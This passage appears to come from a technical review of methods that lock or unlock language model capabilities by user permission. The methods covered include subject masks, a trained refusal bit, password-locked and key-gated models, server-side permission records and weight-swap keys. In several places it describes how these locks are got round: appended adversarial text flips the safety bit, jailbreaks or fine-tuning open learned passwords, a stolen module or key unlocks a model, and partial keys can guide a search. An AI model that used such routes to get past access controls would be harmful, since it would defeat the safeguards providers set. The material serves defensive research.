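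The trend is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited at the largest sizes. The researchers trained three models of each kind at the smaller sizes but only one of each kind at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters. They also changed GRAM's training procedure at 5 billion. Large models are trained by adding up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, every small batch in an update had to follow the same routing. In the largest one, core and auxiliary batches could share an update, and the software kept their gradients apart. At 200 million parameters, this change raised the retain ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely moved the forget ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. The 5-billion-parameter model's unusually good virology score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale, but its suppression of the other subjects is probably comparable with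 that of the smaller models.

### Whether adapters would do

Adapters matched the results of filtering as closely as GRAM did at every size, and they are simpler. The frozen model has never seen the restricted text, so removing the adapter leaves a filtered model, with no need to balance hyperparameters. A developer can also train the base model in the usual way and add the restricted subjects afterwards.

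The two methods differ in when the model learns a subject. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues swapped the module types, giving GRAM low-rank adapters and training small MLPs on top of a frozen model. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the type of module. The researchers concede that their experiments favoured adapters, because the restricted text made up only 1% of the data and an adapter may be too small to absorb much more. For a developer with reliable labels and users who each need one restricted subject, these experiments give little reason to prefer GRAM. It has advantages when labels are missing or when one user needs several subjects.

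### Limits of the evidence

The labels apply to whole collections of text. GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers of every kind, so switching it off removes harmless knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. The educational web pages count as core text, so anything the model learns about viruses from them stays available to everyone. Narrower labels would not fully solve this. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model might learn enough from general biology to help build a biological weapon, and removing all that general biology would make the model useless for biology.

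All of GRAM's scores come from prediction loss, so they can be compared across subjects and model sizes. But nobody has shown what a forget ratio of 0.6 means for a person who asks the model for help with an experiment. The scores are also not directly comparable with Vanagas and colleagues' multiple-choice results.

The models also had no post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Every commercial chatbot goes through this stage, which updates the weights again. Roland and colleagues do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

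### One mask for each document

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide knowledge much more finely. They trained a model with a billion parameters on Wikipedia and gave each of its roughly six million articles its own mask. Each MLP layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. The article's title seeds a random choice of 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool stays off while the model trains on that article. Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 of these neurons on average, so a fixed pool can serve millions of masks.

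Ghosal and colleagues rely on competition, rather than a rule, to limit what the shared neurons learn from each article. Training on every article changes the shared neurons, which interferes with any fact that appears only once. The article's own 100 neurons face much less interference, so they learn the fact first and leave little for the shared neurons to learn. Facts that recur across articles still accumulate in the shared neurons.

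The researchers tested the separation by replacing an article's mask with that of the most similar other article. The model lost access to most facts found only in the original article but kept those that other articles also contain. The result closely matched that of a model retrained without the article.

This controls knowledge, since the model can no longer predict the fact. It is better suited to removing one document on request than to removing a dangerous capability, because a laboratory technique described in hundreds of papers would be stored in the shared neurons and remain after any one paper was removed. Grouping documents by subject avoids the problem. When the researchers gave all seven Harry Potter books a single mask, switching it off raised the loss on the books to that of a model that had never been trained on them. As with GRAM, the developer has to choose the groups before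 training, and the system needs some way to choose a mask for each question.

### A switch for refusal

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) also trains a switch into a model, but this switch controls only the response. The method starts with a finished chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and inserts a small network halfway through its layers. The network reads the prompt's hidden states and sets a safety bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and the later layers also take this bit as input. In training, each of 9,000 harmless prompts appears twice, once with a helpful answer and a bit of 1, and once with a stock refusal and a bit of 0, so the bit is the only clue to which response the model should give.

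When Feng and colleagues set the bit to 0 by hand, the model refused everything. When they set it to 1, the model answered 95.2% of safe test prompts and refused 39.0% of unsafe ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%, so the knowledge behind the unsafe answers was evidently still in the model. When the network set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only about a third of the safe ones. The safe prompts in this test set are written to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

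Jailbreaks succeeded in about 2% of attempts on average, compared with 24% against the original model. However, about one attempt in five succeeded on a set of adversarial questions with extra text appended. Feng and colleagues think the appended text causes the network that controls the bit to set it incorrectly. An attacker who flips the bit this way gets the full knowledge of the original model, much like one who gets past a filter. The design also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%, perhaps because the training data contained no mathematics. Setting the bit by hand requires access to the model's internals, and Feng and colleagues note that a deployed version would need access controls on the bit.

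## What it means for suppression to be reversible

Rauba and colleagues list reversible control among the properties that a model with adjustable privileges needs, and every design in this family promises some version of it. The word can stand for four separate claims about a mask:

- The mask is removable if the operator can leave it out and run the original computation.
- It is invertible if someone who has the masked hidden state can calculate the original one from it.
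- It is restorative if the model behaves the same after unlocking as it did before masking.
- It is exclusive if only an authorised party can unlock the model.

Access control needs an exclusive mask, and a mask can be removable, invertible and restorative without being exclusive. Suppose a developer publishes a model with code that swaps the two halves of the hidden state at one layer, which ruins the model's answers. The mask is removable because anyone who downloads the model can delete the line that makes the swap, and invertible because they can instead swap the halves back. It is restorative because either change brings back exactly the answers the model gave before. But it is not exclusive, since any stranger can make these changes. If outsiders could only query the model, they could not undo the swap.

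The first three properties can occur separately. For example, a projection is removable but not invertible. An operator who has lost the original weights might retrain a masked model until it performs as well as it did before masking, which restores the behaviour without restoring the original computation.

### Maps that lose information and maps that keep it

For a unit vector v, the projection is P(h) = h − v(v·h). Adding any multiple of v to the state leaves the result unchanged, because v·v = 1:

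P(h + cv) = h + cv − v(v·h + c) = h − v(v·h) = P(h)

In the earlier example, v was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state (2, 1, 3) became (0.8, −0.6, 3). The state (5, 5, 3), which is (2, 1, 3) plus 5v, also becomes (0.8, −0.6, 3), as does (2, 1, 3) plus cv for any number c. No formula can therefore recover the original state from (0.8, −0.6, 3) alone.

The operator can still switch the projection off. The server runs the prompt again without it, so the model recomputes the original hidden state instead of recovering it from the masked one. This works as long as the operator still has the prompt and the unedited weights.

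The proof covers every possible vector, but a model only reaches states that some text produces, and these are much easier to tell apart. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts give a standard transformer different final hidden states with probability one, if its weights start at random values and its training is ordinary. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same state. The paper also gives an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from its states at one layer. The algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed state, then moves on to the next position.

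A projection makes two such states equal only if they differ exactly along v, which would usually be a coincidence. Someone with the unmasked weights could therefore, in principle, search for the prompt that produced a masked state and use it to compute the original state. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the difficulty is doing this search efficiently. The theorem has exceptions, such as models that round their numbers coarsely, and it doesn't cover weights that someone has edited by hand. The theorem also concerns the prompt, which the user normally knows already. A capability mask is supposed to withhold what the weights would add to the prompt, and a masked state can identify the prompt perfectly without containing that added information.

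A rotation loses no information, because its transpose undoes it. If R is a rotation matrix and h is a hidden state, then RᵀRh = h. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and a quarter turn the other way brings it back. A permutation, which reorders the entries, is just as easy to undo. Either can make a model useless, because the later layers were trained with each number in its usual place. But a probe trained on rotated states can do as well as one trained on the originals, since rotating its weights along with the states leaves its score unchanged. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* builds its scrambling from operations of this kind.

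A gate of 0.01 is also invertible in exact arithmetic. It shrinks the component of (2, 1, 3) along v from 2 to 0.02, producing (0.812, −0.584, 3), and multiplying that component by 100 restores the original state. If the computer rounds to two decimal places, however, it stores (0.81, −0.58, 3), whose component along v is 0.022, so the multiplication gives 2.2 instead of 2. Most of the information is still there at 0.01, but smaller gates require larger multipliers, which magnify the rounding errors until they are larger than the original component.

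### Which model comes back

Unlocking may restore the original model or an adapted version of it. Rauba and colleagues define the highest privilege setting as the one that returns the original parameters. However, their method trains the factors that replace each weight matrix, so raising the rank to its maximum afterwards gives the user the adapted model. The operator would need a stored copy of the original matrices to restore the original model.

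Rauba and colleagues also use the adapted model at full rank as the baseline for measuring losses from their rank limits, so the measured losses exclude any loss or gain from the adaptation itself.

K-OTG shows the difference between the two baselines, because the developer has to fine-tune the model to install the lock. The correct key exactly reverses the scrambling but not the fine-tuning. When unlocked with that key, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B had a worse perplexity on ordinary text than the original model (31.13 compared with 25.92), but its summaries matched the reference texts more closely. Each test used only 20 examples. An evaluation should therefore score the original model, the fine-tuned model without its mask, and the masked model.

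### Private experts that run only with permission

In *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (August 2026), Huang and Singh directly tested whether a model returns to the same state after losing and regaining access. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for every token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

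Huang and Singh added 16 private experts to each of two late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. They froze the original parameters and trained only the private experts and their router on examples of tool use, where a model has to call the right function with the right arguments. Granting access therefore adds what the private experts learned to the original model, whereas the usual approach starts with the capability in the original model and suppresses it when access is denied.

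The mask acts on the router's scores. Suppose two public experts score 2.0 and 1.2, two private experts score 2.6 and 0.4, and the layer runs the two with the highest scores. Without a mask, it would run one public and one private expert. When access is denied, the mask adds −∞ to the private scores, so both public experts run. When access is allowed, it adds −∞ to the public scores, so both private experts run. The permission comes from the provider's records, never from the prompt. The system denies access if the record is missing or malformed, for instance if it holds the text "true" instead of a yes-or-no value.

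The test switched one trained model from the allow state to the deny state, then to recovery, which grants access again. On two sets of 100 tasks, the outputs in recovery exactly matched those in the allow state, and no private expert ran in the deny state. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a second mixture-of-experts model, gave the same results on one set of 100 tasks.

In the deny state, the model should also match the original, and for DeepSeek it did. For Qwen, the outputs differed on 15 of 100 tasks in the first set and 99 of 100 in the second, although the parameters were identical and no private expert had run. Huang and Singh generated the outputs being compared in separate batches, which they point out can introduce small numerical or scheduling differences. On the second set, the model in the deny state also scored about four percentage points higher than the original. Comparing outputs tests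 the serving software as well as the mask, so a mismatch alone does not prove that a mask has leaked.

Huang and Singh also ran a stress test with 64 scenarios. Some prompts contained claims of a privileged role or instructions to ignore the denial. Other scenarios supplied broken permission records, mixed allowed and denied requests in one batch, or switched the permission back and forth. Of the 152 decisions, 96 were denials, and no private expert ran after any of them. Separate counters attached to the private experts matched the system's logs. Since the prompt has no influence on the permission, clever wording was very unlikely to succeed. The test is therefore better evidence that the software has no obvious bugs, particularly in mixed batches, than that the model withstands adversarial prompts.

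For comparison, Huang and Singh trained a low-rank adapter with almost exactly as many parameters as the private experts and put it behind a similar permission switch. Its outputs in recovery also matched the allow state exactly. But counters recorded parts of the adapter running 1,225 times while access was denied, compared with about 2.9 million times in each of the other two states. The switch was restorative but failed to keep the adapter off, and comparing allow with recovery cannot reveal this because the adapter is on in both states. The leak was only 0.04% of normal use and occurred in one implementation of a switch added after the main experiment, so it is not evidence that adapters in general cannot be switched off.

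A denied user may still have a model with some of the ability, and Huang and Singh do not claim otherwise. The original Qwen solved 56% of the tasks in the first set, and the private experts raised this to 61%. On 75 tasks from an outside test, the score rose from 51% to 72%. On a third test with 160 cases, the score was 15.0% without the private experts and 14.4% with them. The mask controls whether certain parameters run, and how much the model's ability depends on them varies by task. The guarantee assumes that the provider's identity service, routing code and other serving software are intact.

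### States cached under another permission

Switching a mask off and on is safe only if nothing computed in one state is reused in the other, but language models normally reuse earlier computations. From each token's hidden state, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value (this key is unrelated to a user's secret key). The server stores both in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. Several requests can share this cache. If a thousand customers send the same manual before their questions, the server needs to process the manual only once.

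Cached results depend on the mask in force when the server computed them. Suppose an authorised virologist submits a paper and the unmasked model processes it. The cache then holds the model's intermediate results for that paper, including any that draw on its knowledge of virology. If an unauthorised user submits the same paper and the server reuses the cache, the masked model can use results that it could not have computed. If the server instead reuses the masked model's results for the virologist, unlocking does not fully restore the original behaviour.

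Even without an attack, a server could reuse work computed under a different mask. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for the widely used serving software vLLM, explains that the server decides what to reuse by computing an identifier for each block of text. The identifier depends on the block's tokens, all the tokens before them, and extra values such as the adapter in use. Two requests with the same text but different masks get the same identifier unless the operator includes the mask among the extra values. vLLM also accepts an optional salt, a value that limits reuse to requests that share it. The salt is meant to stop users from inferring what others have sent from response times, but using a different salt for each set of permissions would also keep their caches separate.

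Reusing cached computation across permissions is harmless if the computation is identical under both. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that switch on partway through a text, so the versions with and without the adapter can share everything computed before that point, but not what comes after. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) builds this rule into vLLM by adding the adapter's name to the cache identifier only from the switching point onwards. If a mask applies from the first token, the locked and unlocked versions have no such portion to share.

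Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, measured what happens when a server runs an adapter on the base model's cache. When a mathematics adapter for Qwen3-1.7B used the base model's cache for all but the last token of each prompt, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. A second adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. A question-answering adapter lost more on contexts of about 2,000 tokens, falling from 69.4 to 62.8. Reusing an adapter's own cache made almost no difference, so the losses came from mixing the two models rather than from caching itself.

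Rajput wanted to save computation, and his experiment corresponds to the virologist who receives the masked model's cache. It does not measure how much of a suppressed capability would leak from an unlocked cache into a masked model. Without that measurement, an operator has good reason to forbid reuse altogether. Huang and Singh label every cache with the permission and the model version, and their system rejects a cache with the wrong label before the model runs. If a user loses permission mid-conversation, the server has to process the conversation again under the mask. Even then, the earlier unlocked answers remain in the text, where the masked model can read them.

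### Where the unlock information must lie

A developer might want a capability to be permanently deleted for the public and still available to authorised users. There is a simple argument that no system can offer both:

1. The locked model lacks the capability, and the unlocked model has it.
2. Unlocking does not involve learning the capability again.
3. Whatever makes the difference must therefore already exist, in the weights, in the key, or in a part that the provider withholds.
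4. Permanent deletion would leave it in none of these places.

Some locked models still have the capability. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes adapters that make a chatbot refuse requests for features the customer has not paid for, such as mathematics or coding. The base model has these capabilities all along, so unlocking them only requires leaving the adapter out. The suppression is still reversible, since nothing was ever deleted.

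Unlocking could also involve new learning. A provider might delete virology knowledge from every copy of its model and retrain one copy when an authorised laboratory asks. The information would then have to survive in the training data. If the provider keeps the only copy of that data, the data is another withheld part. But most virology papers are public, so a model that had lost the capability could regain it with or without the provider's consent. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that models with a suppressed capability could still acquire it through later training, although they ended at a lower level than models without the suppression. Deletion is therefore not necessarily permanent, because it does not by itself prevent someone from teaching the model the capability again.

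The weights, the key and the withheld part are the only possible hiding places if the unlocked system uses nothing else besides ordinary code. The key is usually too small to hold a capability. A typical cryptographic key has 256 bits, while the virology module in Roland and colleagues' main experiment had 49 million parameters, or about 784 million bits at 16 bits each. A short key can still select or unscramble something stored elsewhere. A key long enough to hold the missing parameters would in effect be a withheld part.

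If the key is short and no part of the model is withheld, the capability must lie in the weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) relies on this. Its models show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and the researchers try to bring it out without the password by fine-tuning. In El Feghali and colleagues' design, a secret key rearranges some of the published weights to produce a second model, so the file also contains everything needed for that model except the key.

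A capability can remain in a model's weights but be inaccessible in practice, which makes it neither deleted nor available. Someone who tried every 256-bit key would eventually find the right one, but there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, far too many for any computer to try. However, the protection is only as strong as the easiest attack, and an attacker who can retrain the weights may not need the key.

A provider may keep several copies of a model, but the last premise treats the whole system as one object. A provider that deletes the restricted modules before publishing a model, as Roland and colleagues suggest, could keep them on its own server for authorised customers. The published copy would then lack the capability, apart from whatever the core had learned. Deletion and authorised unlocking are therefore incompatible only within a single copy. The provider would have to guard the stored modules,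 because anyone who stole them could attach them to the public model and gain the capability.

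## Where the authorisation to unlock is kept

For each request, the operator has to decide whether to lift the mask. Proof of permission can be a password in the prompt, a record about the user on the provider's server, or secret instructions for rearranging published weights. The choice determines who can forge permission, how much a leak exposes, and whether the operator can withdraw permission later.

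### Passwords that a model learns

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, researchers fine-tuned a strong model to give good answers when a password appeared before and after the question, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was absent. For programming, the strong model was DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters and the weak one was Pythia with 1 billion. Someone without the password gets clumsy code instead of a refusal, and may not realise that the model can do better.

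The researchers wanted to test ways of finding a model's hidden abilities, not to control access. They made no special effort to protect the lock against jailbreaks, and a little fine-tuning often opens it.

They also found that separate passwords for separate subjects made worse locks than one password for everything. These models performed better than intended without the password and worse than intended with it, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, such as easy and difficult mathematics problems. The lock spread to subjects missing from its training data, so a provider that locks virology this way might partly lock ordinary medicine too.

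Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, designed a password lock for access control itself. Their key is a string of ten random tokens, which an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The training compares two responses to each question, a detailed answer and a refusal. For a medical question with the key, the preferred response is the answer. For a medical question without the key, it is the refusal. For unrestricted questions, it is always the answer. The loss for each pair is

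L = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

Here r₊ is the logarithm of the preferred response's current probability divided by its probability when this training began, r₋ is the same quantity for the other response, and β is a fixed positive number. Both r₊ and r₋ start at 0, so L starts at −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred response.

GPT-4 gave the locked version of Llama 3 8B a score of 92.5 for its medical answers when the key was supplied, and gave 91.8 to a model fine-tuned on the same medical data without a lock. The locked model chose correctly between answering and refusing in 99.8% of cases. Its MMLU accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 65.2% for the original model. Liu and colleagues also locked facts about fictional authors that they had just taught the model. On these facts, it chose correctly in 94.8% of cases, a modest improvement on the 90.9%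 that a model would have scored by answering every question.

### Why a learned password is not a cryptographic check

An ordinary login system computes a hash of the password, a number that changes completely if a single character changes, and compares it with a stored hash. An almost correct password therefore fails in the same way as a random one. The comparison happens in separate code, which no wording can influence.

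SudoLM's loss rewards the model for responding differently to two kinds of prompt that occur in training, but it never compares two strings. It does not specify what the model should do when nine of the key's ten tokens are right, or when unrelated text happens to produce similar hidden states. Liu and colleagues tried ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and their models refused every time. But Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys, so random guessing was never a promising attack. Near misses, and strings optimised to draw out an answer, would be harder tests.

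An attacker may not need the key. The lock is a form of refusal training, so a successful jailbreak gives access to the same knowledge as the key.

SudoLM has a single fixed key, so one leaked copy unlocks everything for anyone who finds it, and the operator cannot tell which user shared it. To cancel the key, the operator would have to fine-tune the model again until it responds to a new key and ignores the old one. A key in a prompt also ends up wherever prompts do, including logs and shared transcripts. Liu and colleagues name leakage as a risk and the fixed key as a limitation, and suggest using several keys for different levels of access.

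### Labels that the server writes into the prompt

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the secret from the prompt but still relies on the model to decide whether a request is authorised. The server writes labels for the user's permissions into the system prompt, where the user cannot edit them. Documents and tools carry labels for the permissions they require. Before answering, the model writes out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match.

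The training examples include users with the right permissions, members of the public with none, and users whose permissions are valid but wrong for the request, such as an employee with access to finance records who asks for personnel files. The last group is the hardest for a model that has only learned to distinguish insiders from outsiders.

On WMDP questions that the user had permission to ask, Llama 3.1 8B with this training answered 67.8% correctly, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning (68.2%). The same model with SudoLM's training scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. But a rival team ran that SudoLM test, and Liu and colleagues found almost no loss in their own tests. Li and colleagues report that unauthorised requests almost never succeeded.

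The labels are not secret, so there is no password to leak, and the operator can withdraw a permission by changing a record. Enforcement still depends on what the model has learned. If an attacker causes the model to misread a label, or to misclassify what a question requires, the model answers with all its knowledge available.

### Permission records on the server

A server can also decide what to unlock before the model runs. After the user logs in, the server looks up the account's permissions and uses ordinary code to select the mask. Huang and Singh's private experts follow this design, and Rauba and colleagues' rank limits also suit it. In Zhang and colleagues' steering system, the login determines which department's anchor the hidden states move towards. The prompt doesn't affect the selection, so a user can't unlock anything by claiming to be a virologist.

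An attacker has to steal a login or break into the server to forge permission. A stolen login exposes only what that account could reach, and the operator can cancel it without changing the model. A company may not need new permission records. *Permit* (2026), which also edits hidden states according to permissions, is compatible with role-based access control, the common practice of attaching permissions to job roles instead of individuals.

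The disadvantage is that someone has to host the model and guard the weights. El Feghali and colleagues point out that organisations with sensitive data then can't run the model on their own machines, and outside researchers can't study it.

AI companies already restrict some capabilities to vetted users. El Feghali and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defence, both from 2026, as signs that developers want tiered access. They describe existing practice as separate deployments, in which the public gets a model with the restricted capabilities removed or suppressed, and privileged users get access through closed services or internal deployments. These services use specialised versions of a model, monitors on inputs and outputs, and account permissions. None of this requires a mask on hidden states or is evidence that either company uses one.

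### Scrambling hidden states for users without a key

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* adds a scrambling step to a server-side check. It has three roles (general, code and mathematics), each with its own key. The server can either supply the role itself, which the paper recommends, or detect a key at the start of the prompt.

The training data contain every example twice. The authorised copy consists of the role's key, the request and the proper answer. The unauthorised copy omits the key and has a short block marker in place of the answer. The developer trains a low-rank adapter on this mixture with the ordinary next-token loss. The keys are normal strings, not new vocabulary entries.

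The scrambling acts once, after the last layer and just before the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. It reorders the entries, flips the signs of some of them, and applies three reflections. For a unit vector v, a reflection is

h' = h − 2v(v·h)

A reflection subtracts a state's component along the unit vector v twice, whereas a projection subtracts it once. For a hidden state of (2, 1, 3), swapping the first two entries gives (1, 2, 3), and flipping the sign of the third gives (1, 2, −3). The component of this state along v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 2.2, so the reflection subtracts 4.4v and gives (−1.64, −1.52, −3). A second reflection adds 4.4v back, and undoing the sign flip and the swap restores (2, 1, 3). The output matrix was trained on unscrambled states, so it produces nonsense from scrambled ones.

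For each request, the server draws a random number, called a nonce, and derives a new scrambling from it, made up of the reordering, signs and reflections. It does this with an HMAC, a function whose output nobody can predict without a secret that the server holds. An attacker therefore cannot work out one scrambling and reuse it. With the correct key, the server applies the inverse of the scrambling. The paper's formula for authorised requests contains only this inverse, so the scrambling it cancels must happen in an earlier step.

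The table compares the original models with the fine-tuned ones. Summary overlap measures how closely a summary matches a reference text, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Summary overlap | School mathematics | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 0.059 | 94% | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with key | 0.257 | 67% | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no key | 0 | 0% | 1,250,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 0.065 | 35% | 24.5 |
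| Qwen2.5 1.5B, with key | 0.265 | 40% | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, no key | 0 | 0% | 988,000 |

With 20 examples per test, Llama's fall in mathematics amounts to about five questions. The perplexity without a key is more informative. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3.2's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The measured value is ten times higher, which means the model is confidently wrong, as expected after training it to predict the block marker. The hidden states may still contain information about the text.

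The correct key unlocked its role on 91% to 96% of prompts, while a key for another role unlocked it on at most 10%. On six prompts, the authorised output was identical for five different nonces, which confirms that the scrambling and its inverse cancel. The extra steps cut generation speed by about 40%.

The paper assumes a limited adversary, who can send any prompt but does not control the server's secret. It also assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling step and that a trusted service handles the keys. It claims to provide practical access control, not cryptographic secrecy, and its threat model excludes a user with a valid key who trains another model on the answers.

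Under these assumptions, the scrambling adds little. In production, the server returns the block marker to anyone without a key and does not run the model, so an ordinary permission check already blocks them. A thief who copies the weights can skip the scrambling step. K-OTG also gives someone without a key no answer, even to a harmless question, whereas a capability mask gives them a model that is weaker in one subject.

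### A key that selects an adapter

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use a key to switch between low-rank adapters. Their system, LOCKET, is different from He and colleagues' Locket. An organisation trains one adapter on its private documents and another on copies with names and other personal details masked. A small router network picks one adapter for the whole request, and the server removes the key before the model answers.

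The key has to come first in the prompt, and the router reads only the hidden state at that position. Attention in these models never carries information from later tokens back to earlier ones, so nothing the user writes after the first token can affect the router's choice. This follows from the architecture, whatever the router has learned.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary of their version of Llama 3.2 1B in the first position, and only the key selected the adapter with private data. This test is much stronger than SudoLM's thirty random guesses because it covers every token that can occupy the position. A single token can serve as a secret because the organisation keeps its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, private. This tokenizer turns one string of 20 letters and digits into a new token that the public tokenizer lacks. There are 62²⁰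 possible strings, equivalent to about 119 bits. The tokenizer, which is ordinary code, does the exact string comparison, and the router only has to recognise the resulting token.

A stolen key works until the operator replaces it, which requires a new key vector and some retraining of the router, but no change to the adapters. One organisation can also have several keys. In a test with separate adapters for court documents, business reviews and company emails, each key selected its own adapter every time.

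All of this assumes that an attacker can only query the model. Someone with the adapter files could load the private adapter directly. The protection also depends on what the other adapter has learned. Shaaban and Elmahallawy had an attacker use the model to pick which of 50 candidate names filled a gap in a court document. On Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker succeeded in 29.4% of cases with the key and 11.8% without it. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 52.6% with the key and 7.5% without it. Random guessing would succeed in 2% of cases, although context alone may rule out some candidates.

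### A second model in the same weights

El Feghali and colleagues want to publish the weights, so they cannot rely on a server or a private tokenizer. In their Tiered Language Models, the credential is a secret list of which weights to swap with each other. Making these swaps turns the published model into a second one.

Each swap exchanges two attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) or two MLP neurons, always from different layers. A neuron moves together with the weights that read the hidden state and the weights that write to it. Swapping two neurons can change the result because they then run in a different order. Suppose neuron A adds the first entry of the state to the second, and neuron B adds the second entry to the first. If A runs first, the state (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) and then (2, 1). If B runs first, the state stays at (1, 0), and A then changes it to (1, 1).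 Swapping two neurons within a layer would change nothing, because the layer adds up their outputs.

The swaps affect about 5% of the parameters. The key for the smaller of the two test models, which has 180 million parameters, consists of 2 swaps of attention heads and 878 swaps of neurons. The key for the larger model, which has 650 million parameters, consists of 5 attention-head swaps and 2,742 neuron swaps.

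Applying such a key to a finished model only damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU accuracy fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model therefore has to be trained in both arrangements from the beginning, so the method cannot add a lock to an existing model.

The first stage trains both arrangements on the same general English text. Only runs in the keyed arrangement update the swappable 5% of the parameters, while runs in both arrangements update the other 95% equally. The public model also runs the swappable parts, but its errors don't change them. Training can reduce those errors only by changing the other 95%, which makes the public model less sensitive to later changes in the swappable parts.

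The second stage adds the private capability. The researchers freeze the 95% and train the swappable parts on private data in the keyed arrangement. Because these parts also run in the public model, the loss has a second term to protect it:

L = L_private + 0.1·D

L_private is the keyed model's prediction loss on the private data. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the public model's predictions on general text have moved from those it made before this stage. A multiplier larger than 0.1 would protect the public model better but restrict the keyed model's learning more.

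Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. In the 180-million-parameter model, running the keyed arrangement only at every twentieth step reduced the extra compute to about 5%, and after private fine-tuning the keyed model was almost as good at Spanish. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

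### Spanish, instructions and 400 biographies

El Feghali and colleagues tested three private capabilities that stand in for dangerous ones. The first was Spanish, which they taught to the keyed arrangement of the larger model by training it on 4 billion tokens. Its Spanish loss fell steadily while its English loss stayed stable. The public arrangement did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English. In one example, the smaller model was given a Spanish sentence that broke off in the middle of a name. The keyed arrangement continued in Spanish, while the public one finished the name and then switched to English.

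For the second, they taught the larger model to follow instructions, and another language model judged the answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the arrangements with each other. If so, the fall does not mean that the public model became worse.

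The last test used 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The smaller model received three of these facts about a person and had to supply the fourth. After about 25 passes through the data, the keyed arrangement recalled everything, while the public one never gave a correct answer.

A developer can also use several keys to create levels of permission. With three keys for the smaller model, the first unlocked German, the first two together added Turkish, and all three added Spanish. Each language remained available after the next was trained, and the public model's loss changed by less than 0.005. Because the levels are cumulative, this version cannot give one user only German and another only Spanish.

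In all these tests, the models learned the private capability from separate data after pretraining. Both arrangements also learn whatever is in the general text, so a developer who wants to lock virology would have to filter it out of the pretraining data, which raises the same labelling problem that Roland and colleagues studied. The swappable 5% would then have to hold the whole capability, and tests on models this small cannot show whether that is enough for advanced virology.

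### How much part of the key gives away

At its most compact, the smaller model's key takes up 5.85 KiB, or about 48,000 bits. An adapter with similar performance in Spanish is 560 times larger. There are far too many possible keys to try them all, but that alone does not make a lock safe. A newspaper cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand, because a partly correct key reveals parts of words that show whether the solver is on the right track.

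El Feghali and colleagues tested whether their key has this weakness. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps, 100 at each size from 5% to 100% of the key, and measured how well the model recalled the biographies. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply. They also report that fine-tuning the public model did not extract the biographies.

Recall is a coarse measure here, because a model can fail to produce a single correct salary even while the probability it gives to the right one rises slightly with each correct swap. An attacker who knew some of the private data could measure that probability and keep the swaps that raise it. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a structured search for the swaps, and they offer no cryptographic proof.

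The weights also hint at which neurons the key swaps, because these tend to have smaller weights than the others after private training. In the biography model, an attacker who knew how many neurons were swapped and picked that many with the smallest weights would be right about 54% of the time. The attacker would still have to work out how the neurons pair up. Six neurons can be paired in 15 ways, and the smaller model's key involves 1,756 neurons.

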